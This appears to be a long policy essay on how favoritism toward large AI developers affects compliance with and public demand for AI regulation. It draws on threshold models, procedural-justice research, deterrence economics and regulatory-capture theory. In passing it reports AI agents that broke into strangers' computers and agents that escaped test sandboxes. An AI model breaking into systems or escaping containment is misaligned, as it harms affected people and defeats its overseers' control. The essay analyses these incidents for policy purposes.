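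Compliance can still collapse when every company has a threshold of 5. The regulator can exempt four companies and the remaining six will still comply, since each sees five others complying. After a fifth exemption, each of the remaining five sees only four others complying, and all five stop at once. The regulator would have had no warning, because the first four exemptions didn't lead any other company to stop complying.

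The two groups also respond differently when exemptions end. If the regulator ends Company 0's exemption in the first group, Company 0 complies again, Company 1 follows, and eventually all ten comply. In the second group, no company complies again even if the regulator ends all five exemptions, because each is waiting for five others to go first. The legal scholar Dan Kahan makes a related point in *The Logic of Reciprocity* (2003), which contrasts the usual view that people maximize wealth with the view that they return the treatment they get. Reciprocators can settle into more than one stable pattern, so Kahan treats trust as a tool of regulation, whereas the usual theory relies on incentives.

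The effect also depends on which company is exempted. In the first group, exempting Company 9 leaves the other nine complying, while exempting Company 5 leaves five. All compliance collapses only if the regulator exempts the one company that would have complied no matter what. That company is probably the least likely to lobby for an exemption, so the worst case is less plausible than it looks in the table. However, the model counts every company equally, and a small developer may care far more about what OpenAI does than about what its other competitors do.

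Real companies also don't follow exact thresholds. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, simulated groups whose members sometimes act before reaching their threshold or fail to act after reaching it. With a little randomness, a single missing person made much less difference to the outcome. At the lower of the two noise levels they mainly used, someone in a crowd of 100 who is one person short of their threshold still has about a 45% chance of acting. One company is a much larger share of a group of ten, so the same formula gives a company that is one short only a 12% chance of complying in any round. Randomness therefore protects a large population of businesses better than it protects a handful of frontier developers.

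Macy and Evtushenko also point out that Granovetter's article did not test the model on real behavior. Applying it to AI would require knowing the companies' thresholds, which are hard to discover because a company has no reason to announce how much cheating by others it would tolerate. Without that information, there is little basis for a confident prediction about whether one exemption will ruin AI oversight.

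### Voice, respect and explanation

Regulators can influence whether people see them as fair. In their OECD evidence review, *Perceived Fairness and Regulatory Policy* (2016), Lind and the economist Christiane Arndt identified three main drivers of perceived fairness. People want voice, meaning a chance to give their views to someone who considers them, as well as respect and an explanation of the decision. For a developer facing an order to restrict a model, this could mean a meeting before the decision, officials who take its engineers seriously, and written reasons that answer its arguments.

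None of the three factors requires a regulator to treat two companies alike. *Creating Trusted Regulatory Policy* (Lind and Arndt-Bascle, The Regulatory Review, 2018) lists a fourth, lack of bias, which bears much more directly on favoritism. It may also be the hardest to demonstrate. A regulator can give a developer a hearing and written reasons within that developer's own case, but to show that it isn't biased, it has to let outsiders compare cases, and trade secrets often make that difficult.

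Lind and Arndt-Bascle argue that fairness works only if people perceive it. They cite an OECD survey of 34 countries and the European Commission. Most of them require public consultation on new laws and regulations, but regulators responded directly to people who commented in only a minority. Where regulators didn't respond, commenters couldn't tell whether officials had read their comments carefully.

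This advice could tempt a regulator to make its process look fair without making it fair. The OECD paper warns that people tend to react very negatively when they discover that a seemingly fair process was not fair. Suppose an agency invited small developers to comment on a testing standard after privately settling the text with the largest ones. The consultation might please the small developers for a few months. If emails later showed that their comments could not have changed the standard, they would probably be angrier than if the agency had not asked. By that logic, a regulator that has already made up its mind would do better to admit it and give its reasons.

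### Predictions for AI oversight

Supporters of this view would expect favoritism to do the most damage where the law depends on goodwill, as it does for the disclosure of many AI incidents. Most incidents fall below the legal reporting thresholds, so authorities often learn about them only if a developer comes forward. Anthropic, which found its own break-ins by searching its records, later faced official questions in the United States and Europe. If other developers believed that a better-connected company could have kept quiet without consequences, they would have less reason to search their own records.

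But a developer might keep quiet simply because disclosure leads to subpoenas, whether or not it thinks the authorities are biased. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to look at reports that carry no risk of a penalty, such as confidential accounts of near misses. If developers that perceived favoritism filed fewer of these reports too, fear of punishment would be a poor explanation for their silence.

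Voluntary commitments should weaken as well. Levi uses the term "contingent consent" specifically for cases where a government asks people to volunteer, and the six AI companies' promise to the White House to hire outside auditors fits that description. If one of the six missed the December deadline and the White House said nothing, the other five could decide that the promise was optional. A company could evade it without openly breaking it, by hiring an auditor on time but giving it too little access to find anything.

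The third prediction is that smaller developers and businesses would evade the rules. Some would ignore the EU's duty to label deepfakes, or leave information out of their reports to California, an omission for which small companies face no civil penalty. They can rarely see whether similar businesses are complying, but they can read about Google in the news. One well-known case of leniency could therefore influence them more than thousands of unreported decisions to comply.

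However, evasion by small companies would not prove that they resent favoritism. Levi (2022) mentions a British study from the COVID-19 pandemic which found that people were less likely to follow the rules if they were less able to afford to. A start-up with no lawyer may skip a report because it doesn't know the report is required or can't spare the staff to write it. Regulators who mistook this for a protest against favoritism might investigate Google more aggressively instead of giving the start-up the simpler form it needed.

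### From individuals to companies

One objection is that most of this theory comes from studies of individuals. Tyler interviewed people about the police and courts, Levi studied taxpayers and soldiers, and Fischbacher and colleagues tested students. The review by Chan and colleagues covers 123 policing studies with about 200,000 participants. It also examines the link between fair process and legitimacy, so it does not establish whether people then obey. The criminologists Daniel Nagin and Cody Telep have questioned whether the policing research shows cause and effect.

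The proposed psychology is hard to apply to a company. Lind and Arndt-Bascle cite brain scans in which fairness activated pleasure centers and unfairness activated pain centers, but a corporation has no brain. Chan and colleagues found that part of the link between fair policing and legitimacy is explained by social identity, people's sense of belonging to the same group as the authority or to the community it represents. They note that protesters may see the police as hostile outsiders. American developers may see officials in Brussels in much the same way, and fair treatment by the AI Office might then do less to win them over.

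Defenders of the theory can answer that people make a company's decisions. An engineer chooses whether to mention a strange test result, and a compliance officer chooses whether to report it or look for a loophole. If they think the regulator is a fraud, they may do the minimum even when the board's policy is to cooperate. Defenders can also point to evidence from outside policing. Chan and colleagues report strong support for the theory in workplaces and courts, and other researchers have applied it to schools and families. This shows that the theory works for several kinds of authority, but most of that research was still about authority over individuals rather than companies. Makkai and Braithwaite's study of nursing homes is closer to the case of AI, but they too had to question individual managers.

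Another defense doesn't depend on psychology. Granovetter assumed that people weigh costs and benefits, and companies certainly do. If a safety test delays a product by two months, a developer that runs the test while its rival skips it may lose customers. Such a developer has a threshold even if nobody who works there cares about fairness. This makes it quite plausible that noncompliance would spread among companies, but the explanation no longer involves legitimacy, because the developer would lose the same customers whether the regulator spared its rival out of favoritism or lacked the time to review the rival's case.

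## The view that distrust increases demand for regulation

Favoritism that makes companies less willing to obey rules could also make the public want more of them. Someone who reads that an AI model broke into a stranger's computers and nobody paid a fine may conclude that the law is too weak. That person would have to sacrifice almost nothing for a stricter law, unlike the taxpayers and soldiers in Levi's work.

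The best-developed version of this argument comes from economics. *Regulation and Distrust* (Aghion, Algan and colleagues, 2010) argues that people in countries with bad governments ask for more government intervention because they expect businesses to harm them and will accept a corrupt regulator if it stops some of the harm.

### A model with corrupt officials

In the model, each person first becomes either civic or uncivic, mainly through upbringing. Uncivic people harm others when they run a business, for example by polluting, while civic people don't. Everyone then votes on whether people may open businesses freely or need an official's permission. The officials come from the same population and can't tell which applicants are civic. A civic official turns everyone down to be safe, while an uncivic one grants permission for a bribe, which civic applicants refuse to pay.

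Suppose a society has 100 people, all uncivic. Each could run a business, with earnings spread evenly between $0 and $100, and each business would do $125 of damage to society. An official makes the most money by charging a bribe of $50, because a higher price drives away too many applicants and a lower one brings in too little from each. Only the 50 people whose businesses would earn more than $50 pay it, and their businesses earn $75 on average.

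| Policy | Businesses that open | Earnings | Damage | Net result for society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No regulator | 100 | $5,000 | $12,500 | –$7,500 |
| Corrupt regulator | 50 | $3,750 | $6,250 | –$2,500 |
| Total ban | 0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |

The table leaves out the bribes because they only move money from one citizen to another. The corrupt officials make society $5,000 better off by accident, because the bribes they charge keep out half the harmful businesses. A total ban would be better still, so citizens who know that their officials are corrupt want both to keep those officials and to have tighter control. With these numbers, the society votes for regulation whenever fewer than about 56 of its 100 members are civic.

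The corrupt society is also stable. In the model, people run businesses by day and work as officials at night. An uncivic person makes an average of $12.50 from business after paying bribes and another $25 from taking bribes, while a civic person makes nothing, so parents have no reason to raise civic children. The other stable outcome is a society in which everyone is civic. It needs no regulation, so there are no bribes to collect, and civic people do slightly better because the model gives them a small advantage in business.

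An exemption for a large AI developer resembles one of these purchased permits, even if no bribe is involved. But the case for a corrupt regulator depends on which businesses it lets in. Aghion and colleagues assume that every uncivic business does the same damage. If instead the 50 most profitable businesses did $250 of damage each and the others did none, corrupt officials would let in all the harmful businesses and keep out all the harmless ones. Society would then lose $8,750, compared with $7,500 with no regulator. People who believe that AI oversight stops small developers but not the most dangerous models could reasonably want to abolish it.

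### Surveys of trust and regulation

Aghion and colleagues measured distrust mainly by the share of people who say that "you need to be very careful in dealing with people" rather than that most people can be trusted. They measured regulation by the number of steps needed to open a business legally. Across 57 countries, distrust alone accounts for about a third of the variation in regulation. At a given level of income, education and population, a country with 10 percentage points more distrust has about 15% more steps. The correlation does not hold among poor countries. Aghion and colleagues attribute this partly to former socialist countries, which had high distrust but light regulation. The number of steps to open a business is also a poor measure of safety regulation, since a country that makes it easy to start a company can still make it hard to sell a dangerous product.

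Comparisons of people within the same country avoid some of these problems, but the differences are small. People with no confidence at all in major companies scored about 0.2 points higher than others on a 10-point scale of support for the government doing more to provide for people. That scale is closer to a measure of support for welfare than of support for controlling companies.

*Trust and Regulation* (Pinotti, 2009) used a more relevant question, whether the state should give firms more freedom or control them more effectively. Among 37,222 people in 32 countries, the odds of wanting more control were about 15% lower for people who trusted others than for distrustful people in the same country. If half of the distrustful people wanted more control, about 46% of the trusting people would too. A four-point gap could matter in a close vote, but it leaves most of the disagreement about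 regulation unexplained.

Neither study measured whether people thought powerful companies escape the rules. A person can trust strangers and most companies but still believe that a few well-connected companies get away with too much.

### Distrust of companies and distrust of officials

Perceived favoritism casts doubt on both the company that did wrong and the authority that let it off. Most of the survey evidence suggests that distrust of officials doesn't make people want less regulation, which could otherwise cancel out the effect of distrusting companies. In Aghion and colleagues' data, people with no confidence in civil servants wanted about as much government responsibility as everyone else. Pinotti found that trust in parliament, civil servants and the courts made no significant difference either. In *Why does the confidence in companies, but not the confidence in the government…*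 (2022), the economist Czeglédi combined separate analyses of many countries and survey years. Confidence in companies reduced demand for regulation, especially in individualist countries, but confidence in government had no clear effect.

This counts against the idea that people weigh bad companies against bad officials, because then their opinion of the officials should matter. Czeglédi suspects that most people never make the comparison and instead imagine a regulator without the obvious faults they see in the market, a mistake economists call the nirvana fallacy. Another possibility is that people want to punish businesses they dislike. The economists Rafael Di Tella and Robert MacCulloch proposed this in 2009 to explain why corruption can increase support for regulation, since people may blame the rich businesspeople who profit from it. If they are right, news that an official had done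 Google a favor could lead people to demand tougher rules for Google, even though the same official would enforce them.

Other results suggest that the quality of officials matters. Pinotti found that, among countries with similar incomes, distrust of others increased demand for control more where officials were less corrupt. Pitlik and Kouba (2014), in *Does social distrust always lead to a stronger support for government intervention?*, studied more than 100,000 people in 37 developed countries and found that the effect of trusting other people depends on how much confidence a person has in the state and in companies. They also point out that Aghion and colleagues tested their most surprising claim, that people want regulation even from a corrupt government, only indirectly and only in former socialist countries.

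*Radical Distrust* (Pitlik and Rode, 2019) found that people who trust others hold more moderate views on government intervention, based on data from up to 190,000 people in 68 democracies. Distrust might therefore push some citizens toward very strict AI rules and others toward none, with little change in average support.

### Changes within one country

Comparisons between countries are weak evidence of how one country will react to a scandal. In Pinotti's data, 68% of Danes but only 13% of Portuguese trusted most people. On the 10-point scale of support for controlling firms, the Danes averaged 4.4 and the Portuguese 5.5, a difference of about one point. A single scandal is unlikely to change trust by anything like the 55 percentage points that separate the two countries. The model also concerns values that parents pass on to their children, whereas anger over a hacking incident can come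 and go within a month.

The end of socialism in Europe comes closer to testing change over time. Aghion and colleagues treat it as a sudden loss of state control in societies with little trust. Their model predicts that corruption and demand for control will then rise while trust falls. They compared surveys from around 1990 and 2000 in former socialist countries with surveys in other developed countries. The share of people who thought taking a bribe could be justified rose by 7.7 percentage points more in the former socialist countries. The belief that competition is harmful rose by about half a point more on a 10-point scale, and support for government ownership rose by a similar amount, though that estimate is less certain.

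The evidence on trust is weaker. Distrust of civil servants rose by 12.5 percentage points more in the former socialist countries, but distrust of companies and of other people did not rise significantly more. Aghion and colleagues conclude that the findings confirm all their predictions, although the trust results only partly support them. Many people also lost their jobs in those years, which alone might have made them want more state control, but the economists found that unemployment, growth and inequality explained the change in attitudes much less well than the transition itself. Even so, the study covers the collapse of an entire economic system, which is very different from a few companies escaping a fine.

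Calcagno and Jackson, in *Social Trust and Regulation*, tested whether changes in trust came before changes in the amount of regulation in the United States from 1973 to 2017. They report that higher trust seems to reduce regulation in finance. The trust survey did not run every year, so they estimated 19 of the yearly figures. They measured regulation by counting words and restrictions in federal rules, which can grow whether or not the public asks for more regulation.

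### The American regulatory state

The strongest historical parallel to the complaint about AI companies comes from the United States between 1887 and 1917. In *The Rise of the Regulatory State* (2001), Glaeser and Shleifer argue that Americans turned to regulatory agencies because large companies had corrupted the courts. Railroads and industrial firms bribed judges and juries, hired better lawyers and dragged out cases for years. By one estimate, families of workers killed in industrial accidents received eight months' pay on average, and about 40% received nothing. Popular magazines fed growing public anger with reports on corruption. Congress created a railroad regulator in 1887 and passed food, drug and meat inspection laws in 1906.

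Glaeser and Shleifer also explain why a regulator might be harder to corrupt than a court. Suppose a safety measure costs a railroad $1 million and cuts the chance of an accident from 10% to 5%. If the railroad pays only when an accident happens, a court has to charge it more than $20 million per accident to make the measure worthwhile. An inspector who catches half of the railroads that skip the measure needs to fine them only a little over $2 million. If a railroad can escape any penalty by spending $5 million on bribes and delay, it will spend that much to avoid the court's penalty but not the inspector's smaller fine.

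This history supports the idea that people who see powerful companies escape the law will demand more regulation. But the main reforms came years or even decades after companies had grown large enough to corrupt the courts. Glaeser and Shleifer suggest that reform was slow because too few voters had suffered from the corruption at first. Reformers could also turn to new agencies that had not yet disappointed anyone. Americans who are angry that prosecutors have not charged AI companies could put their hopes in a new AI agency, but this would be harder if they already thought the companies controlled it.

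Glaeser and Shleifer conclude that a country whose judges and regulators are both very easy to corrupt should leave markets alone. In *Regulation and Distrust*, which Shleifer co-wrote, a corrupt regulator is better than none. The two models differ in what corruption does. In the earlier one, a company that corrupts the regulator carries on as before, so the rule prevents no harm and the money spent on escaping it is wasted. In the later one, the cost of the bribe keeps some harmful businesses out. A weak AI regulator could fit either model. It might let OpenAI skip a test but still stop a careless start-up, or it might create paperwork without preventing any harm.

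### Regulation that keeps distrust alive

Demand for regulation can be strong under a bad government. In surveys from the 1990s, about 92% of Russians wanted the government to control wages by law, compared with less than half of people in the Nordic and English-speaking countries. Few would say the Russian state was better run. In the model of Aghion and colleagues, regulation lets uncivic officials collect bribes, which makes it profitable to be uncivic, and the resulting distrust keeps demand for regulation high.

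Something similar could happen with AI if voters demanded a licensing system and officials then granted exceptions to well-connected developers. Each public exception would give voters another reason to demand stricter licensing, which would make exceptions more valuable. However, in a rival model by Carlin, Dorobantu and Viswanathan (2008), regulation can instead increase trust in markets under some conditions, particularly when people otherwise gain little from being trustworthy. An AI regulator that treated companies consistently might have that effect.

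High support for regulation in a poll therefore doesn't mean that people approve of the regulator or will help it. The AI Office could have overwhelming public support for its rules and still hear from very few witnesses because people expect it to let Google off.

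## The view that penalties matter more than fairness

An economist might say that developers' opinion of the AI Office hardly matters, as long as the office catches and fines those that break the rules. On this view, compliance depends on the chance of detection, the size of the penalty and the company's ability to comply. Favoritism does harm only if it makes penalties less likely, and a regulator that everyone considers biased could still get good results by inspecting often.

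### Becker's condition

Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, assumes that people break a rule when they expect to gain more from doing so than from using their time and money in other ways. Offenders have the same basic motives as everyone else, but their costs and benefits differ. Becker, an economist at the University of Chicago, meant this to cover tax evasion and white-collar crime as well as robbery, so it extends easily to companies. If a company cares only about its average gains and losses, it complies when:

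cost of compliance ≤ probability of a penalty × size of the penalty

Under the AI Act's limit of 3%, a developer with a worldwide turnover of €60 billion could be fined at most €1.8 billion. If testing and securing its models properly would cost €90 million, or 5% of that maximum, compliance would be worth the money only if the developer saw at least a 5% chance of having to pay the maximum. But the act requires fines to be proportionate, and to have the same effect, a smaller fine would have to be more likely.

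| Fine the developer expects if caught | Share of turnover | Chance of a fine that makes compliance worthwhile |
|---|---|---|
| €1.8 billion | 3% | 5% |
| €600 million | 1% | 15% |
| €180 million | 0.3% | 50% |
| €60 million | 0.1% | No chance is high enough |

In the last row, the developer saves €30 million by breaking the rule even if it is certain to be caught.

In this simple version, halving the probability and doubling the fine leaves the incentive unchanged. Becker pointed out that a government could then save money by catching very few offenders and fining them heavily. The AI Act's cap on fines rules that out. If the chance of a fine were only 2%, the fine would have to be €4.5 billion, or 7.5% of turnover, to justify the €90 million. The AI Office therefore has to deter large developers mainly by being likely to catch them, or by threatening other penalties. A year-long withdrawal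 of a model that earns €2 billion a year would cost its developer more than the maximum fine.

Many people and companies obey rules even when the expected penalty is too small to explain their compliance, which is a problem for this view. *Deterrence Theory*, a chapter in a handbook on compliance, lists "abnormally" high levels of compliance among the facts that are hard to explain with the theory. Legitimacy is one possible explanation, but so are habit, conscience and fear of bad publicity.

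### Unfairness or a lower risk of punishment

Suppose the same developer thinks it has a 6% chance of paying the maximum fine. Its expected penalty is €108 million, so it spends the €90 million needed to comply. Then the regulator drops a case against a rival for the same breach. If the developer now puts its own chance at 4%, its expected penalty falls to €72 million and it stops complying, even if nobody at the company is offended by the regulator's decision.

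Tyler and Levi would both predict that compliance falls after a rival escapes punishment, Tyler because the regulator has lost legitimacy and Levi because it has broken its side of the bargain. The legal scholar van Rooij warns in *How to Punish a Corporation* that news may increase rule breaking if it shows that punishment is rare or that procedures are unfair. A single story about a well-connected company that escaped a fine can easily show both.

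The two explanations call for different remedies. If the developer is reacting to a lower risk of penalties, the regulator could repair the damage with more inspections, even while it kept sparing the favored rival, but more inspections would not resolve the grievance if the developer is reacting to unfairness.

An experiment could separate the effect of perceived unfairness from the effect of a lower risk of being fined by varying the reason for a regulator's leniency and the risk of a fine independently. Researchers could tell compliance managers that a regulator had dropped a case against another company, either because that company had political friends or because the regulator had lost the evidence in a fire. They would also tell each manager whether their own company's chance of a fine had stayed the same or fallen.

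| Why the other company escaped | Manager's own risk of a fine | Prediction if only fairness matters | Prediction if only penalties matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political friends | Unchanged | Less compliance | No change |
| Political friends | Lower | Less compliance | Less compliance |
| Lost evidence | Unchanged | No change | No change |
| Lost evidence | Lower | No change | Less compliance |

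The managers would have to believe what the researchers told them about their own risk, which would be hard for someone who has just read about a corrupt regulator. Researchers should therefore also ask the managers what they think their risk is.

In an experiment reported in *Turning the corner on procedural justice theory* (Trinkner and colleagues, 2019), almost 400 young people from a study in New Hampshire read about Edward, who asks the police for a permit to play music in a park. The officer refuses in every version of the story, but in some versions a friend from another band has received a permit because his parents know an officer. Readers thought the officer less fair and less legitimate in those versions. The effect on legitimacy was roughly half the effect on fairness. This is good evidence that favoritism alone can make an authority seem somewhat less legitimate, although the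 experiment did not test whether anyone then broke a rule.

Researchers could also test this view with records of real companies, by looking at which ones comply less after a regulator spares a company with political friends. Other well-connected companies learn that they would probably escape too, so they should comply less if only penalties matter. Companies without connections learn little about their own risk, and might even expect the regulator to make an example of them. If fairness matters, they should also comply less, perhaps by more than the well-connected companies. The study would have to leave out the spared company's direct competitors, because they might cut corners just to keep their costs as low.

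### Nagin and Telep's critique

Nagin and Telep published their critique of the policing research alongside Tyler's reply in the Annual Review of Law and Social Science (volume 13, 2017). They accepted that people who think the police act fairly also tend to see them as legitimate, and that people who see them as legitimate tend to obey the law. But they argued that nobody had shown that making the police act more fairly through policy makes people more likely to obey the law.

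The correlation could have other causes. A shoplifter may excuse the theft by deciding that the police are unfair, or a difficult upbringing may lead to both shoplifting and distrust of the police. Similarly, a developer that has skipped a safety test has a motive to call the regulator biased.

Tyler agreed there was little research on whether fair policing leads to compliance, but replied that extensive work in social psychology and management, some of it experimental, made the theory plausible enough to guide reform. Nagin and Telep welcomed the concession and said the main remaining disagreement was how to describe the evidence to policymakers.

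In *Procedural justice and legal compliance*, Nagin and Telep (2020) looked at newer studies and reached a similar conclusion. They argued that people form their view of the police over a lifetime, under the influence of family, community and history, so a few polite encounters are unlikely to change it. They considered this a deeper problem than the lack of randomized trials. They also doubted that fair policing would do much to prevent crimes such as robbery, because the laws against those crimes have a lasting legitimacy of their own.

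Neither of these arguments applies well to AI. The AI Office's enforcement powers are only a few months old, so one early case could strongly shape its reputation. People also don't grow up believing that it is wrong to release a model without a summary of its training content. When a rule has little moral force, people's opinion of the authority behind it may matter more.

The evidence on cause and effect is mixed. *The Process-Based Model of Policing Revisited* used three rounds of surveys with 617 people, mostly from high-crime areas of Baltimore. It found little evidence that earlier views of police fairness affected people's later sense of duty to obey, and some evidence of the reverse. In New Hampshire, Trinkner and colleagues had surveyed the same young people up to three years before the experiment. Their earlier opinion of the police did not predict how fair they thought Edward's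 officer was, which counts against the reverse explanation. But those who had reported more delinquency in two of the three earlier surveys judged the officer more harshly.

Vaughn, Feigenberg and Luben (2021), in *Procedural Justice Training for Police*, describe a laboratory experiment that supports Tyler. People who watched a video of a fair traffic stop reported a stronger obligation to obey the police, and those who watched an unfair stop reported a weaker one. Results from police training were less clear. Of three studies that measured what happened on the street, one found fewer complaints and less use of force, another found fewer arrests, and the third found no clear fall in the use of force. Fair treatment probably changes what people say about obeying, but there is much less evidence that it changes their behavior.

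### Reviews of corporate deterrence

The evidence that penalties make companies comply is not much stronger. *Corporate Crime Deterrence* (Simpson, Rorie and colleagues, 2014) reviewed 265 studies of how laws, penalties and regulators affect corporate offending. It calculated 25 average effects for different kinds of intervention and data. Sixteen pointed toward less offending, but only four of those were statistically significant. Penalties on their own had no consistent effect on companies or individual managers.

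The results for regulatory policies, which include inspections, contradicted each other. Studies that compared groups of companies found a large reduction in offending, while those that measured correlations found a slight increase that could have been due to chance. Combinations of interventions worked more consistently, but the effect was small. The average correlation for companies was 0.11, so the combined interventions accounted for about 1% of the differences in offending. *What Works?* (Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues, 2016) found the same pattern in a smaller set of 58 studies and recommended regular inspections together with cooperation or education.

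Ishwardat, van Steenbergen and colleagues reviewed 35 studies in *Stimulating Regulatory Compliance and Ethical Behavior of Organizations* and viewed inspections more favorably. Six of nine studies linked inspections to better behavior, compared with six of 12 for penalties. A Canadian review of workplace safety, which AWCBC summarizes, found that inspections reduce injuries when they lead to citations or penalties. That fits Becker's condition that enforcement, even with large fines, works only if violations are both detected and penalized.

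These reviews could understate or overstate deterrence. Regulators often inspect the worst companies most, which can make inspections look useless or even harmful. But Simpson and colleagues found that weaker study designs tended to show stronger deterrence. Ishwardat and colleagues counted the studies that found an effect but did not compare effect sizes, and only three of the 35 studies they reviewed were experiments.

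One study in their review came close to testing Becker's condition. It found that companies' compliance was unrelated to their beliefs about the chance of detection and the likely penalty, but companies that saw a higher risk of a facility being closed complied more. If AI developers are similar, the threat of having to withdraw a model may improve compliance more than the threat of a fine.

The same review gives some support to the claim that fairness adds little. When a regulator took an informal approach without coercion, companies viewed it more favorably but did not comply more. However, all eight studies of personal beliefs and values, such as a sense of duty, linked them to better behavior. In one survey of Danish farmers and American homebuilders, 80% said that a duty to comply motivated them, while only 40% of the farmers and 29% of the homebuilders said that fear of penalties did.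 People may prefer to credit their conscience, though. A farmer can also feel obliged to follow the law while thinking that the inspector is corrupt, so a strong sense of duty does not show that perceived fairness matters.

None of the 35 studies tested why an intervention worked. A fine may increase compliance because other companies fear being fined next, as Becker would expect, or because they are relieved to see a cheat fined, as Levi would expect.

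### Companies that cannot comply

Some companies break rules because they do not understand them or cannot follow them. In Ishwardat and colleagues' review, five of the six studies that examined knowledge linked it to better compliance. One study of small and medium-sized organizations found that technical help from the regulator worked about as well as inspections. Penalties improved compliance among medium-sized organizations but not small ones. Another study found that sending out information had no effect, so information alone may not be enough.

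Even a large fine will not make an advertising agency follow the EU's labeling rule for deepfakes if the agency has never heard of the rule. Van Rooij adds that corporate offenders often do not know how the authorities enforce the law and do not recognize major cases. News that Google had escaped a fine might not change these companies' sense of fairness or their estimate of the risk, because they would not hear about it or would not see how it applied to them.

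Large developers have lawyers to explain the rules, but they may still lack the technical means to comply. If nobody yet knows how to reliably contain agents like the ones that escaped from OpenAI's tests, a bigger fine will not immediately produce a better sandbox, although it might lead the company to run fewer dangerous tests or spend more on containment.

Lack of money and staff is a less convincing general explanation for noncompliance. Five of the eight studies of organizational size in Ishwardat and colleagues' review found that larger organizations were less likely to comply, and the results for financial resources were mixed. A regulator would probably be wrong to assume that large developers will comply because they can afford to.

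## Two views of different rules for large and small developers

People who call AI oversight unfair often want opposite reforms. Some think the largest developers escape rules that bind everyone else, so they want governments to apply those rules strictly. Others think only the largest developers can afford to follow AI rules, so they want fewer rules. Equal treatment would not satisfy both groups. For example, if California imposed every duty in its AI law on every developer, the law would be more equal, but start-ups would have more reason to object to it.

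### Stigler's theory of regulatory capture

George Stigler, an economist at the University of Chicago, argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries usually obtain regulation for their own benefit. Politicians need votes and money, and an industry can supply both. The public rarely resists because each person loses so little. Suppose a rule would bring three companies $100 million each and cost 300 million people $1 each. Each company could sensibly spend millions lobbying for it, but hardly anyone would spend an afternoon opposing it to save $1.

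Stigler listed four benefits an industry may seek: subsidies, barriers against new competitors, restrictions on substitute products, and help fixing prices. Critics of AI companies have found a rough counterpart for each in state tax exemptions, licenses for large models, limits on open-weight models, and permission for competitors to agree on a slowdown.

The theory is easy to abuse, because a critic can treat a company's opposition to a rule as self-interest and its support for the same rule as capture. A fair test must be based on who gains from the rule. AI companies also disagree about what would benefit them. In July 2026, more than 50 signatories, including Amazon, backed a letter supporting open-weight models. Anthropic did not sign, although Amazon is its largest investor, according to State of AI's *Everyone Signed the Open-Weights Letter Except Anthropic* (2026).

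### Three critics of the AI companies

In September 2026, three American commentators accused AI companies of shaping the rules to suit themselves. Matt Stoller, who writes about monopolies, thinks the immediate danger is letting the people who build AI decide how governments control them. In *Under Cover Of AI Doomsday, Big Tech Is Writing Its Own Rules*, Stoller (2026) blames a failure to govern powerful people more than he blames the technology. Readers who agree can point out that no company has yet paid a penalty for the break-ins of 2026, although this is largely because hacking law requires intent.

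Stoller also accuses AI executives of having "engineered a slow-motion panic" shortly before Anthropic's expected sale of shares. But his account includes the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who accused the company of gambling with people's lives, and Anthropic's executives seem unlikely to have arranged that.

Zephyr Teachout, a law professor at Fordham University, makes a more detailed case in The Capitol Forum's *The AI Industry Wants Out of the Law* (2026). AI companies have asked for a regulator that deals only with AI, immunity from laws against collusion, and preemption, in which federal law overrides state law. Teachout argues that all three would replace ordinary law with special treatment. One explanation for the requests is habit, because Section 230, a US law, has shielded internet platforms from many ordinary lawsuits for three decades, and AI companies share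 investors and staff with those platforms. Another explanation is that "new regulatory regimes are far easier to control than old ones".

Teachout would rather rely on liability. A company that has to pay for the harm it causes should find it hard to raise money for a dangerous product, especially since US securities law requires it to tell investors about serious risks. Anthropic evidently expected investors to be less cautious. *The AI "owners" are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026) reports that about 80 of the 261 pages in Anthropic's leaked prospectus dealt with risks, including existential ones, but the company still sought a valuation above $2 trillion.

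Teachout accepts that AI needs extra safety laws but wants legislatures to add them to existing laws. Teachout also wants state attorneys general and private citizens to be able to sue, so that an industry that captured one federal agency could not stop enforcement everywhere. Some of this happened after the break-ins, when California and other states acted under consumer protection law.

Washington Examiner columnist Timothy Carney argues in *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants* (2026) that "capture" is the wrong word, because big business does not need to capture regulations that it created. An established company can gain from a rule that costs it money if the rule hurts its rivals more. For example, a yearly audit that costs $2 million would take 0.02% of revenue from a developer with $10 billion in revenue, but 20% from one with $10 million. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic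 Armageddon* compares such rules to letting the makers of new drugs design the approval process for generic ones.

Teachout's argument predicts that large companies will try to escape strict rules, while Carney's predicts that they will welcome strict rules that small rivals cannot afford to follow, so evidence for one argument is often evidence against the other.

### The request for an antitrust waiver

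US antitrust law forbids competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress. He warned that some of this coordination would be "legally challenging" and would need government support. According to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026), he also asked in the essay for a narrow antitrust waiver for certain safety conversations.

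Two days later, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company did not intend to wait for an exemption. OpenAI then confirmed that it had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. On 18 September, four consumers sued the three companies and SpaceXAI, alleging that they illegally agreed to slow the improvement of competing products. The plaintiffs describe the agreement as "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". They do not allege that the safety concerns are fake, but they treat the request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew the legal risk.

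The companies argue for a waiver on the grounds that a developer that slows down alone may lose customers, so each may be willing to slow down only if the others do. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that fear of antitrust scrutiny may deter even clearly beneficial cooperation. A proposal in Lawfare would have Congress copy an existing antitrust exemption for companies that share information about cybersecurity. The agencies could also issue guidance without waiting for Congress.

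Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, dismiss the request for an exemption as "a ruse". Evan Miller, an antitrust lawyer, takes a milder view in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, arguing that companies already have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests.

In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of the antitrust experts who answered a question about a formal exemption opposed it, but many wanted guidance from the antitrust agencies. One pointed to a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another objected that the agencies have neither the authority nor the expertise to weigh safety against competition. The Chamber, a business lobby, chose the experts, so their answers are more useful for learning the arguments than for judging what the profession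 thinks.

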